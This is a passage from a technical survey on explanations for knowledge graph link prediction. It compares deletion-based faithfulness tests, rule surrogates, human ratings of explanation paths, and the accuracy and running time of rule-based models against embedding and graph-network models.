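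Deleting a triple can also make the model's predictions worse in general. Suppose Anna's internship and studies are the only triples about her. Without the internship, the model has half as much data for learning her vector, and its answers to every question about her may get worse, including what languages she speaks. Google could then fall in the ranking even if the internship was no better a clue to her employer than any other fact. Deleting a random triple about her instead shows how much of the fall comes from having less data. On WN18RR, the loss of data accounts for only a small part of the effect. To save time, researchers usually delete the triples for all the test predictions before retraining, so a deletion meant for one prediction can harm another.

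The way researchers calculate ranks can also make a prediction's rank fall, even when no score has changed. In the earlier ranking for speaks(bernd, ?), english stood at rank 3 because the evaluator had removed german, a known true answer. If a researcher deletes speaks(bernd, german) and also drops it from the list of known answers, german counts as an error and english moves to rank 4. An older test protocol made changes of this kind. Betz showed that they lowered ComplEx's MRR on FB15k-237 from 1 to 0.756 without any retraining. The full attack lowered it to 0.619, so nearly two thirds of the apparent effect came from changing the list of known answers.

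Finally, longer explanations have an advantage because deleting more triples usually lowers the answer's rank further. Lonardi and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge length and effect together. If deleting one triple moves an answer from rank 1 to 16 and deleting two moves it to 31, neither explanation is clearly better.

### eXpath and combined evidence

*eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2025) combines rules, because choosing a triple by the single strongest rule ignores triples that support a prediction through several weaker ones. The program finds all paths of up to three triples between the two entities and groups them by their sequence of relations. It then checks each group against the model. For paths through Anna's studies and her university's cooperation with Google, it trains a copy of anna's vector without her studentAt triples and a copy of google's without its cooperatesWith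 triples. If google's score falls in both cases, the program keeps the group and turns it into a closed-path rule, whose body connects the two entities in its head. The program also uses rules with constants, such as the rule that films in Japanese come from Japan.

Each triple next to one of the two entities then gets a noisy-or score from the rules that use it. A triple at one end of a chain counts for only part of the rule's confidence. If both ends are equally relevant and a direct link counts in full, the scores for Anna's triples are:

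- internAt(anna, google): 0.64
- studentAt(anna, uni): 1 − (0.78 × 0.795) ≈ 0.38
- locatedIn(google, city): 0.22
- cooperatesWith(uni, google): 0.21

The triple locatedIn(uni, city) gets no score because it contains neither anna nor google. The explanation is the one to four highest-scoring triples.

Sun and colleagues tested eXpath on four graphs and three embedding models, again with 100 predictions at a time. They compared it with Betz's method and with Kelpie, which searches for influential triples by retraining a copy of one entity's vector. The table shows the share of MRR lost after deletion and retraining, so a higher share is better here.

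| Graph and model | Betz, one triple | eXpath, one triple | Kelpie, up to four | eXpath, up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 cases | 0.492 | 0.494 | 0.590 | 0.663 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.684 | 0.688 | 0.891 | 0.887 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.172 | 0.233 | 0.434 | 0.452 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.104 | 0.130 | 0.143 | 0.327 |

When limited to one triple, eXpath is on average no better than the simpler method. Its advantage is that it can select several, which matters most for ConvE on FB15k-237. The results don't include retraining with nothing deleted, which by itself lowered ConvE's MRR on FB15k-237 by 18% in Betz's experiments. The two set-ups differ, but losses of 10% or 13% are too small to show that an explanation is faithful.

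One case shows why it can be necessary to delete several triples. ComplEx predicted that Jonathan Pryce acted in the third *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. Betz's method deleted the triple that lists the second film as the third's prequel, but this had no effect because the graph also lists the third film as the second's sequel. eXpath's four triples included Pryce's roles in the first two films, and deleting them reduced the prediction's reciprocal rank to almost zero. A deletion may therefore have no effect simply because another triple contains the same information.

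Sun and colleagues also report that combining eXpath with other methods gives better explanations. For each prediction, they keep the explanation that caused the larger fall in rank. But retraining makes ranks vary by chance, so picking the larger of two falls would exaggerate the fall even if both explanations were equally good. This probably accounts for some of the reported improvement.

### Fitting rules to the model's verdicts

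Another approach is to learn rules from the model's answers instead of from the stored facts. The resulting set of rules is called a surrogate, because it stands in for the model. Galárraga (2023), in *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, builds one in three steps:

1. Score many true and made-up triples of one relation with the embedding model, and use a threshold to label each as accepted or rejected.
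2. Run AMIE to find rules that predict these labels from the facts in the graph.
3. Fit a logistic regression that gives each rule a weight, so that the rules together reproduce the labels as well as possible.

Galárraga then compared the surrogate's answers with the model's on triples held back from the fitting. The study varied the rule language (whether rules could name particular entities, as in "people with US nationality speak English") and the locality of the surrogate, which could cover a whole relation, a cluster of triples with similar vectors, or only triples that share an entity with the prediction. The table shows how often, on FB15k-237, the surrogate scores a triple that the model accepts higher than one it rejects. Guessing would give 0.5.

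| Model | No named entities, whole relation | No named entities, one prediction | Named entities, whole relation | Named entities, one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| TransE | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| HolE | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Rules that name entities match the models far better than general rules do. Using a separate surrogate for each prediction makes general rules worse, probably because they need varied data, and adds little here to rules that name entities. It helps more when the surrogate ranks possible subjects. For ComplEx, the MRR on that task was 0.13 with general rules and one surrogate for the whole relation, 0.31 with rules that name entities, and 0.44 when each prediction also had its own surrogate.

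These good results cover only part of the graph. For ComplEx, general rules explained 18 of the 237 relations, rules with named entities explained 58, and adding clusters raised this to 130. WN18RR and YAGO3-10 had no usable general rules. Even with named entities in its rules, the surrogate for ComplEx on WN18RR scored only 0.55 for whole relations and 0.68 for single predictions. The surrogates are also very large. The one for TransE on FB15k-237 has 134,000 rules with nonzero weights.

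Some individual rules are still informative. One rule for ComplEx was that authors are male, which suggests that the model picked up a bias in its training data. ComplEx and TransE shared rules for only 3 of 47 relations. If the two models rely on different patterns, a method that gives every model the same explanation must sometimes be wrong about one of them.

Agreement with the model's predictions doesn't show how the model made them. The invented model that always predicts google as the employer doesn't use internships. But in a cluster where all the internships were at Google, the internship rule would match every prediction the model made for those interns. Galárraga accepts that such rules don't reveal causes.

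### KGEPrisma and nearby vectors

*From Latent to Lucid* (Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) presents KGEPrisma, a method that assumes a model treats triples with similar vectors alike for similar reasons. To explain a prediction, KGEPrisma finds the 40 training triples with the closest vectors and keeps the entity pairs that the graph connects by the predicted relation. It makes a false pair from each true one by replacing one of its entities with a random one. It then lists the patterns of relations around all these pairs and fits a simple statistical model to find the patterns that best separate true pairs from false ones. These patterns become rules, and their groundings become the explanation. KGEPrisma can also show the same pattern in a similar case, such as another pair of people who know each other through a colleague.

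The embedding model determines which examples KGEPrisma compares and how much weight each one gets, but the labels come from the graph. KGEPrisma's rules therefore describe what is true of similar triples, which may differ from what the model learned from them.

Wehner and colleagues tested this by deleting all the triples in the explanations of 30 perfectly ranked predictions and retraining, and they repeated this ten times. The table shows the remaining MRR, so lower is again better. KGEPrisma has three versions, each with a different statistical model. Kinship is a small graph of family relationships.

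| Graph and model | Nothing deleted | Random path nearby | Betz | Kelpie | KGEPrisma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.26 to 0.38 |
| Kinship, TransE | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.51 to 0.58 |

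No method is best for every model and dataset. All the methods failed for TransE on FB15k-237, where most of the perfectly ranked triples linked an entity to itself, such as a university listed as its own campus. Such predictions don't depend on the surrounding triples, so there was nothing useful to delete.

DistMult's MRR of 0.00 means that the right answers typically fell to ranks in the hundreds or lower. One explanation was that an actor's net worth is in US dollars because the budgets of three of the actor's films were. This is sensible, but it involves several triples. The tables don't show how many triples each method deleted, and the random comparison removed only one path per prediction. Some of KGEPrisma's advantage could therefore come from the general damage done by larger deletions. A fairer comparison would delete the same number of random triples around the same entities.

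### Paths without rules or retraining

Graph neural networks use the stored triples at prediction time, so researchers can delete a triple and recompute the score without retraining. *Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Chang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces Power-Link, which uses this property to find paths instead of rules. For each prediction, Power-Link trains a small network to score the surrounding triples. The small network learns to give high scores to triples that together form paths between the two entities, while preserving the original network's prediction when these scores scale that network's messages. Power-Link then shows the best paths. A path such as Anna's studies followed by her university's cooperation with Google applies only to her and, unlike a rule, has no general pattern or confidence.

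Chang and colleagues deleted the five best paths for each of 500 predictions on FB15k-237. This lowered the rank of 83.6% of predictions for WGCN with DistMult, but only 22.0% for CompGCN with DistMult. The shares for PaGE-Link, an earlier path method, were 83.2% and 21.8%, so the choice of network made far more difference than the choice of method. CompGCN's low share fits the earlier finding that it ranks answers equally well with random neighbours, because paths can't explain much if a network barely uses the stored triples around an entity.

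Rescoring avoids the chance variation of retraining, but the model may still handle unfamiliar gaps in the graph poorly. When Kubo and colleagues deleted random triples, their original network lost more accuracy than their evaluation network, which they had trained on incomplete graphs. Both networks had lost the same evidence, so the difference probably reflects how well each one handles gaps. Deleting a path can therefore lower a score because the model handles gaps poorly, even if the path wasn't the reason for the prediction.

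## Whether people find the explanations reasonable

A deletion test can show that a model depended on Anna's internship, but a person has to judge whether the internship is a sensible reason to think she works for Google. For *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected such judgements on more than 100,000 paths. They were mainly interested in multi-hop models, which learn by trial and error to walk through the graph from the subject of a query to an answer and present the route as the explanation.

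Lv and colleagues labelled the routes of one such model, MultiHop, and found more than 60% of them unreasonable, although most developers had assumed that these routes made sense. In one example, a model correctly answers that Chuck Connors died of natural causes. Its route is that Connors died in Los Angeles, Jack Kemp was born there, and Kemp died of natural causes. A route through almost anyone else would have led to the same answer, because natural causes are the most common manner of death.

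### Scoring paths by hand

The benchmark uses WD15K, a graph of 15,817 entities with readable relation names from Wikidata. For each test triple, Lv and colleagues listed every path of up to three triples between its two entities, about 16 million in all. Replacing the entities with variables reduced these to 96,019 rules, and each path took the score of its rule. For each rule they selected for labelling, annotators judged up to ten example paths as reasonable (1 point), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0), and the average became the rule's score. Two rules show the range:

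- 0.9: instrument(X, Y) ← occupation(X, A), uses(A, Y)
- 0.0: castMember(X, Y) ← producer(X, A), spouse(A, Y)

Under the first rule, guitarists play the guitar. Under the second, the spouse of a film's producer acts in the film. The annotators rejected all four examples of the second rule, even though its predictions were correct. One of these predictions was that Julie Andrews was in *Victor/Victoria*, which her husband produced.

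The table shows how often each model found a path to the right answer, the average score of its best paths, and the product of the two, all on a scale from 0 to 100. RuLES is the embedding-guided rule learner from Ho and colleagues, and RuleGuider is a version of MultiHop that gets extra reward for following AnyBURL's rules.

| Model | Kind | Path found | Path score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
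| AnyBURL | Rules | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| AMIE+ | Rules | 77.0 | 42.1 | 32.4 |
| RuLES (HolE) | Rules | 91.7 | 34.0 | 31.2 |
| Neural-LP | Rules from attention | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 |
| RuleGuider (DistMult) | Multi-hop | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| MultiHop (DistMult) | Multi-hop | 89.4 | 30.6 | 27.4 |
| MINERVA | Multi-hop | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Best path in the graph | | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

AnyBURL came first overall, largely because it nearly always found a path. Its paths scored 38 on average, below "partially reasonable". Neural-LP had by far the most sensible paths but found one for only a tenth of the test triples. This fits the later finding that the rules extracted from such models don't cover most of the models' predictions.

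The last row shows that even someone who always picked the best-rated path would score only 63. Some facts have no good explanation within three triples. Cause of death and religion were among the lowest-scoring relations, while headquarters location and languages spoken were among the highest.

The test also relied on AnyBURL's own rules. Annotators fully labelled only the 15,458 rules that AnyBURL had learned with a confidence of at least 0.01. The 75,027 rules it had not learned all got the same score, 0.069, based on a sample of 500, so even a sensible path outside AnyBURL's list scored close to zero. To check for distortion, Lv and colleagues had annotators label 300 actual paths from each model. MINERVA's overall score rose from 19.8 to 25.3 and AnyBURL's fell from 38.0 to 35.9, but AnyBURL still led the next-best model by five points.

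Rule confidence was a poor substitute for the annotators' labels. When Lv and colleagues derived the path scores from AnyBURL's confidences, the models' overall scores differed from those based on direct labels by 11.8 points on average, compared with 1.8 points when they used hand-labelled rules.

All nine models in the benchmark date from 2020 or earlier, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest. *SQUIRE* (2022), which presents a model that generates paths one step at a time, used the same three-point scale on FB15k-237. Its paths scored higher than those of MINERVA and MultiHop, but its developers did the rating. Both tests covered only paths to correct answers, so neither shows whether a reader would notice that a prediction was wrong.

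### A quiz about attention

In *Explainable Subgraph Reasoning for Forecasting on Temporal Knowledge Graphs*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2020) asked people about explanations based on attention. Their model, xERTE, forecasts events in a graph whose facts have dates. For one query, it predicts whom the politician Catherine Ashton will visit on 9 November 2014.

The model starts with all its attention on Ashton. It samples earlier events that involve her, favouring recent ones, and divides the attention on her among the entities in those events, using weights that depend on the query. It then divides each of those entities' shares in the same way, keeping only the links that carry the most attention. If an entity has a share of 0.5 and one of its links has a weight of 0.4, that link carries 0.2. After three rounds, the answer is the entity with the most attention, which here is Oman. The most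 important link is that Ashton expressed an intention to meet or negotiate with Oman five days earlier.

Attention is therefore used directly as the score, whereas KBGAT has a decoder after the attention. The weights still come from vectors that people can't interpret, so the diagram shows where attention is high but not why.

Han and colleagues gave 53 people an online quiz with seven rounds. Each round showed a real event and four statements about earlier events, two with high contributions in the model and two with low ones. Respondents chose the most relevant and the most irrelevant statement, then ranked all four. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the model. On average, 70.5% of answers were correct, and the majority was correct on 18 of the 21 questions.

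Someone guessing at random would get each of the first two questions right half the time. A ranking is correct if it puts the two high-contribution statements first, as 4 of the 24 possible orders do. Guessing would therefore give about 39% overall, so the respondents clearly did better than chance.

But respondents could get five of the quiz's seven rounds right by looking for names, because the two statements that the model favoured were the only ones that mentioned both parties to the event. For example, one event was that Ukraine's head of government considered a policy option with Angela Merkel, and the two "relevant" statements were the only ones that mentioned Merkel.

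Respondents also had only four statements to choose from. For an agreement between Raúl Castro and Barack Obama in December 2014, one of the favoured statements was that Dmitry Medvedev made statements to Obama in January 2009 and that Castro negotiated with Medvedev two days later. A respondent might well prefer this to Castro's visit to Angola without thinking it a good reason to expect the agreement. The quiz included no explanations from rules or any other model, so it doesn't show whether people would have preferred those.

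### Evidence for drug candidates

Experts in drug discovery want to know how a drug might work, which is a stricter test than whether a path looks sensible. Sudhahar, Ozer and colleagues (2024), in *An experimentally validated approach to automated biological evidence generation in drug discovery*, describe how the company Healx uses AnyBURL to find new uses for existing drugs. For each proposed drug, a program collects every path that fits one of the rules behind the prediction. For isoetarine, one rule had three such groundings, but a well-studied drug can have thousands. The program therefore filters them in four steps:

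1. Drop rules with more than one link from a disease to a broader or narrower category, or more than two links that record only trials or similar early-stage evidence.
2. If a drug both treats a disease and is in trials for it, keep the path with the treatment.
3. Add paths that combine the strongest links found so far, even if AnyBURL did not produce them.
4. Keep only paths through a gene or biological pathway that curators consider important for the disease.

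Sudhahar and colleagues tested this on approved drugs, after removing the direct links between the drugs and the diseases. The table gives the total number of paths for all the drugs.

| Disease | All short paths | From AnyBURL's rules | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease (45 drugs) | 719,203 | 156,254 | 34,738 |
| Cystic fibrosis (17 drugs) | 310,901 | 112,276 | 44,025 |

That still leaves almost 800 paths for each Parkinson's drug and about 2,600 for each cystic fibrosis drug. For Fragile X syndrome, a rare genetic disorder with no approved treatment, the program kept 249 paths for the drug sulindac and 324 for ibudilast, few enough for experts to review.

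Drug discovery scientists had separately picked the rules they thought could produce useful evidence, and the filter kept all of them. This doesn't show how much of what the filter kept was useful.

The filter ignores confidence because the experts often found the most confident rules uninformative. One typical rule predicts that a drug for one disease also treats a related disease in the same branch of the classification, which doesn't explain how the drug works. Rules that lead from a drug through a gene and a pathway to the disease had lower confidence but were more informative.

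AnyBURL ranks candidates by their most confident rules, so the filter can remove the rules that put a drug at the top of the list. The remaining paths may be better evidence that the drug works, but they explain less accurately why the model proposed it. The third step can also add paths that played no part in the prediction.

The laboratory test used mice with a mutation that causes a version of Fragile X syndrome. Other prediction models had already suggested sulindac and ibudilast, and both drugs had improved the mice's behaviour and cognition. Sudhahar and colleagues measured gene activity in the brain after two weeks of treatment and compared it with the paths. Sulindac reduced the activity of three genes named in its paths, *PTGS1*, *PTGS2* and *MAPK3*. They list six genes for ibudilast, and the activity of five changed significantly.

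These results support the biology described by the paths, but it is hard to judge how strongly. The paper lists which genes from the paths responded to the drugs, but doesn't report how many did not respond. More than 1,300 genes responded to ibudilast and more than 3,200 to sulindac, so some matches would occur by chance. Ibudilast blocks the enzyme made by *PDE4D*, yet the gene unexpectedly became more active. Sudhahar and colleagues suggest that the body could be compensating. Even if every gene in the paths had responded, that would show that the drugs affect these genes, not that the paths determined AnyBURL's ranking.

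*Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports a smaller assessment, in which two life sciences graduates rated ten pairs of explanations from Hetionet from 1 to 5. Each pair had one explanation from REx, a new path-finding method, and one from MINERVA. REx did better on all ten, but it was compared only with MINERVA, which had also scored poorly with Lv and colleagues' annotators.

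### Rules in plain English

Readers find the rules difficult partly because of the notation. A relation in Freebase can have a name such as /travel/accommodation/price_range, and many are much longer. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025), in *Rule2Text*, used language models to put rules from AMIE into words. Three annotators with experience of logic rated the results for 100 rules on two five-point scales, one for clarity and one for correctness, which meant that the sentence contained every part of the rule in the right logical order.

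| Language model | Correctness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.28 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.45 | 4.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.67 | 4.70 |

These models are old, so wording a short rule correctly is probably no longer a serious obstacle. The annotators also rated how much sense the rules themselves made, giving them an average of 2.58 out of 3. The sentences for longer rules were less accurate, but the annotators thought the rules made slightly more sense, so a clumsy sentence can hide a good rule.

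A fluent sentence can also hide a bad rule. Gemini expressed one rule as "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range", which sounds as though it has no exceptions. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li accepted rules with a confidence as low as 0.1, so readers need to see the confidence, as they do with rules in their original notation. Gemini only rarely added a note that a rule was probably flawed.

People can disagree even about the wording. In *Rule2Text*, a shorter paper with the same main title, Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues (2025) asked three annotators to choose the better of two sentences for each of 100 rules. All three agreed on 48% of the rules, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random.

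Language models can also write a convincing explanation from very little information. In *HypoKG* (2026), language models wrote biomedical hypotheses, either from a whole path in a graph or from only its two endpoints. Three experts with doctorates compared the two hypotheses for each of 55 paths without knowing which was which. For 50 of the paths, all three found speculative leaps in the hypothesis written from the endpoints alone.

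Another proposal is to use fewer rules and chain them. *Interpretable Link Prediction via Neural-Symbolic Reasoning* (Castellano Ontiveros, Bonabi Mobaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents concept-based relational models, which start with an embedding model's scores for individual facts and repeatedly apply rules to them. Each prediction comes with a proof tree, for example that the United States is in the Americas because it borders Canada, which is in North America, which is in the Americas. On WN18RR, the models use 28 rules, while AnyBURL uses more than 75,000.

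Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues argue that such proofs resemble human reasoning and are easier to follow than AnyBURL's rules. That is plausible when the comparison is with the whole rule set, but a reader of a single AnyBURL explanation sees only the rules that apply, and each is one step deep. The paper measures accuracy and how often the model agrees with the embedding model, but it has no user study to test the claim.

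### Predicting the model's answer

The test of whether an explanation helps people guess a model's answers also works for link prediction. *LP-DIXIT* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025) applies it with language models in place of human users, and the results agreed overall with evaluations by real users. The most effective explanations consisted of a single fact, but in eXpath's deletion tests, explanations of up to four triples affected the model more than single triples did. The explanation that helps a reader most may therefore leave out some of what the model relied on.

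Using language models as readers saves a lot of work, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanation. With a graph of general knowledge, for example, a language model could use its training data to answer contains(?, Darwin) with Australia, without reading any explanation. It would then mispredict the output of ComplEx, which ranked South Australia first.

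In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied a similar test to language models' explanations of their own answers. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The researchers found that such expectations were often wrong, and that more plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate expectations.

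### Foolish reasons that are true of the model

People can give a high rating to a path that the model never used, like the internship in the invented example of a model that always answers google. They can also give a low rating to an accurate explanation, which is harder to recognise because a low rating seems to show that something is wrong with the explanation. For example, the path from Chuck Connors to Jack Kemp is a ridiculous reason to think that Connors died of natural causes. But if the model answers such queries by finding any dead person nearby, the path accurately describes what the model does, and a more sensible path would hide how ridiculous its method is.

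How a developer responds to low ratings therefore matters, because choosing a path that looks more reasonable after the prediction changes only what the reader sees. RuleGuider's extra reward for following good rules changed how the model searches, and its paths improved too.

A model can also score fairly well on accuracy by exploiting biases in a benchmark, without any meaningful reasoning about relations. On a University of Mannheim web page about their 2026 paper *A Simple Baseline for Inductive Knowledge Base Completion*, Meilicke, Gemulla and colleagues report that the usual way of building one family of benchmarks introduces such biases into the graphs. Annotators would give a faithful explanation of such a model's predictions low marks, but it would be very useful to the model's developer because it would show that the model relies on these biases.

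Sometimes the annotator is wrong. One of AnyBURL's rules in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings in the Biomedical Domain* is that drugs associated with granuloma, a small area of inflamed tissue, are also associated with high blood pressure. Most people know too little medicine to judge this, so their ratings would mainly measure how familiar the idea sounded.

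## What each approach costs in accuracy and computing time

A developer who uses a rule-based model from the start gets readable explanations that are certain to match the model, but the rankings may be worse or the running times longer. Betz and colleagues compare their models with several others on standard benchmarks, and the table shows the MRR for a selection. LR+ is the version of logistic regression with squared weights.

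| Model | Kind | FB15k-237 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max+ | Rules | 0.331 | 0.497 |
| Top-5 noisy-or | Rules | 0.348 | 0.498 |
| LR+ | Rules, learned weights | 0.365 | 0.500 |
| Dense aggregator | Rules, combined by a transformer | 0.335 | 0.507 |
| Neural-LP | Rules from attention | 0.240 | 0.435 |
| ComplEx | Embedding | 0.348 | 0.477 |
| RESCAL | Embedding | 0.357 | 0.468 |
| A*Net | Graph network | 0.411 | 0.549 |

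RESCAL is the best of the seven embedding models compared on FB15k-237. Max+ ranks answers less well than RESCAL on that dataset, but LR+ ranks them slightly better. On WN18RR, even Max+ beats all seven embedding models. The dense aggregator is much harder to explain and gains little accuracy.

A*Net, a graph network that follows only the most promising paths, is clearly the most accurate on both graphs. Out of 1,000 queries on FB15k-237, it ranks the right answer first for 321, compared with 279 for LR+ and 246 for Max+. A developer who chooses rules therefore loses about 42 correct first answers per 1,000 queries with LR+, and another 33 with Max+, which needs no learned weights.

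A change of settings can easily outweigh such differences. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, measured an MRR of 0.25 for AnyBURL on FB15k-237. That is as far below Max+ in the table as Max+ is below A*Net. They used PyClause's default settings and gave every tied candidate the worst rank in the tie, while Betz and colleagues break ties at random. If German, French and Italian tie for first place and only one is the hidden answer, random order gives it an average reciprocal rank of 0.61, while the worst-rank rule gives it 0.33. Rules produce many ties, so this difference in handling them probably explains part of the gap.

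### Running times on large graphs

Wikidata5M has 20.6 million training triples and Freebase has 338.6 million. For graphs of this size, Betz and colleagues used Max+, their most efficient way of combining rules. The times below for AnyBURL cover learning the rules and answering the test queries. The times for the embedding models cover training and, in most cases, the search for good settings.

| Graph | Model | Total time | MRR |
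|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO3-10 | AnyBURL, 1,000 seconds of learning | 21 minutes | 0.565 |
| YAGO3-10 | Best ComplEx | over 20 hours, without the search for settings | 0.576 |
| Wikidata5M | AnyBURL, 100 seconds | 25 minutes | 0.310 |
| Wikidata5M | AnyBURL, 10,000 seconds | 4.8 hours | 0.353 |
| Wikidata5M | ComplEx | 0.8 to 2.3 days | 0.308 |
| Wikidata5M | KGT5 (a transformer) with ComplEx | about 10 days | 0.336 |
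| Freebase | AnyBURL, 100 seconds | 25 minutes | 0.699 |
| Freebase | AnyBURL, 10,000 seconds | 3.4 hours | 0.711 |
| Freebase | Best ComplEx | over 8.9 hours | 0.678 |

On the two largest graphs, AnyBURL was both faster and more accurate. The times are only roughly comparable, because Betz and colleagues took the embedding models' times from other publications, where the models often ran on several GPUs or machines, and estimated some of these times from a diagram. The table contains no graph network like A*Net, so it doesn't show that rules would outperform the strongest competitor at this scale.

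Learning more rules makes each query slower to answer. On Wikidata5M, AnyBURL answered the 10,642 test queries in 21 minutes with 85,000 rules. With 4.3 million rules it took almost two hours, or about 0.7 seconds per query. An embedding model uses most of its computing time before the first query.

A small rule set is much less accurate. With its default settings, which exclude named entities and rare patterns, AMIE learned 3,700 rules for Wikidata5M in about the same time as AnyBURL's shortest run. Its MRR was 0.188, compared with 0.310 for AnyBURL. When Betz and colleagues allowed rules with named entities, AMIE did not finish within 24 hours.

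### Rules against KBGAT

Hoang-Minh set out to compare rule-based methods with KBGAT, the attention model that Anna's weights come from. Hoang-Minh concluded that GCAT, a refined version of KBGAT, consistently outperforms rules, but the result tables compare GCAT only with embedding models. Hoang-Minh describes running a rule-based model on an ordinary laptop but doesn't report its accuracy or running time.

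GCAT's MRR on FB15k-237 is 0.435, which would put it ahead of A*Net. This figure warrants caution because in 2020 Zhiqing Sun and colleagues traced KBGAT's original scores to a leak of test data. Hoang-Minh discusses a different leak, the reversed triples in two older benchmarks, but doesn't mention the one in KBGAT's evaluation. On WN18RR, GCAT's MRR is 0.430, well below the 0.497 that Max+ reaches in the tutorial.

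A better comparison uses Li and colleagues' corrected version of KBGAT. On FB15k-237, it ranked the right answer in the top ten for 53.1% of queries, and LR+ did so for 53.8%. The two figures come from different experiments, so the small difference means little, but they don't suggest that replacing rules with KBGAT's attention weights would improve accuracy.

### New entities

ComplEx needs a trained vector for every entity, so it can't predict links for an entity added after training. Rules that name no particular entities apply to new ones immediately. In inductive link prediction, the training and test graphs share relations but no entities. Anil, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2023) found in *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules* that AnyBURL mostly did worse at this task than NBFNet, a graph network that combines paths much as RED-GNN does, even though such rules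 seem well suited to it. The researchers suspected two causes.

Rules lose accuracy partly because they give no score to candidates that no rule predicts. Suppose rules predict three of 1,000 candidates and the right answer is not among them. Anil and colleagues put the remaining candidates in random order, so the right answer would rank about 500th on average. NBFNet scores every candidate and might rank it fourth, for a reciprocal rank of 0.25 instead of almost zero.

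The other is how AnyBURL weighs evidence. Its Max+ aggregation uses weaker rules only to break ties and ignores extra groundings of a rule.

To separate the two causes, Anil and colleagues fixed them one at a time. They used NBFNet to order the candidates without a rule, and a small graph network, CompGCN, to reorder those with one. The benchmarks are samples from larger graphs, and the table shows the MRR for four of the twelve:

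| Benchmark | AnyBURL | Candidates without a rule ordered | Candidates with a rule reordered | Both | NBFNet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, version 1 | 0.355 | 0.429 | 0.370 | 0.444 | 0.454 |
| FB15k-237, version 4 | 0.318 | 0.347 | 0.383 | 0.411 | 0.447 |
| WN18RR, version 1 | 0.391 | 0.395 | 0.681 | 0.685 | 0.702 |
| NELL-995, version 3 | 0.391 | 0.455 | 0.347 | 0.412 | 0.452 |

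On the first benchmark, most of the gap came from candidates without a rule, while on WN18RR nearly all of it came from how AnyBURL used its evidence. In WN18RR, a single path between two words, such as "unlike" and "unsimilarity", is often weak evidence of a link, but several paths together strongly suggest one.

Reordering made the ranking worse on NELL-995. The dataset's triples come from text and contain many errors, so AnyBURL learns many useless rules. For example, one path supports "tigers are wild animals" with the triple "wild animals prey on tigers". A more sensible path connects tigers to elephants, which are wild animals, through something they have in common. When most paths are like the first, relying on the rule with the highest confidence is safer than combining the paths.

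How far rules trail in accuracy also depends on the experiment. Anil and colleagues ran AnyBURL for only ten seconds, and they warn that papers on this task use the test data in incompatible ways. Xu (2026), in *QORH*, reproduces published scores for the same twelve benchmarks. In that table, NBFNet gets 0.307 on the first version of FB15k-237, not 0.454, and RuleN, AnyBURL's predecessor, gets 0.668 on the first version of WN18RR, far above AnyBURL's 0.391. RuleN beats NBFNet on seven of the twelve benchmarks. The two explanations for the gap are convincing for the gap Anil and colleagues measured, but its size is much less certain.

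### Letting a network rank the rules' candidates

Reordering with CompGCN is itself a hybrid method, and it keeps part of the explanation that rules provide. For each candidate, Anil and colleagues take the five groundings whose rules have the highest confidence, or a few more if there are ties, and merge their triples into a small graph. For worksFor(anna, google), this graph would contain the five triples about Anna, her university and Google. CompGCN receives only these triples and each entity's distance from anna and google. It can learn that two of the three paths are not independent because they share the triple about her studies.

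The rules still explain why google is a candidate and which facts the network could use, but not the score. Their confidences determine which groundings CompGCN receives, but the network then weighs those groundings itself. A candidate without a rule has no such explanation, because NBFNet alone determines its rank.

Anil and colleagues also tried a hybrid that relies much less on the rules. AnyBURL only divides the candidates into those with a rule and those without, and NBFNet orders each group. Every candidate in the first group ranks above every candidate in the second. This hybrid had a higher MRR than NBFNet alone on all twelve benchmarks, for example 0.501 against 0.437 on the second version of NELL-995. They take this as a sign that NBFNet learns misleading patterns, which the rules partly screen out. Learning the rules takes ten seconds, but a rule now explains only why a candidate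 is in the first group, not why google ranks above siemens if both are in it.

A hybrid can also average the two kinds of score. Meilicke and colleagues combined AnyBURL with embedding models in 2021, for graphs whose entities are all known in advance. Here is an invented example of simple averaging, with the embedding model's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Candidate | Rule score | Embedding score | Average |
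|---|---|---|---|
| google | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| siemens | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Siemens ranks first, although the rules alone give Google a higher score. A user who asks why would see the rule behind Siemens's score of 0.20, which contributes 0.10 to the average of 0.55. The other 0.45 comes from the vectors. An accurate display would show both contributions and make clear that the rules alone would have put Google first.

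### Using rules to shape a network

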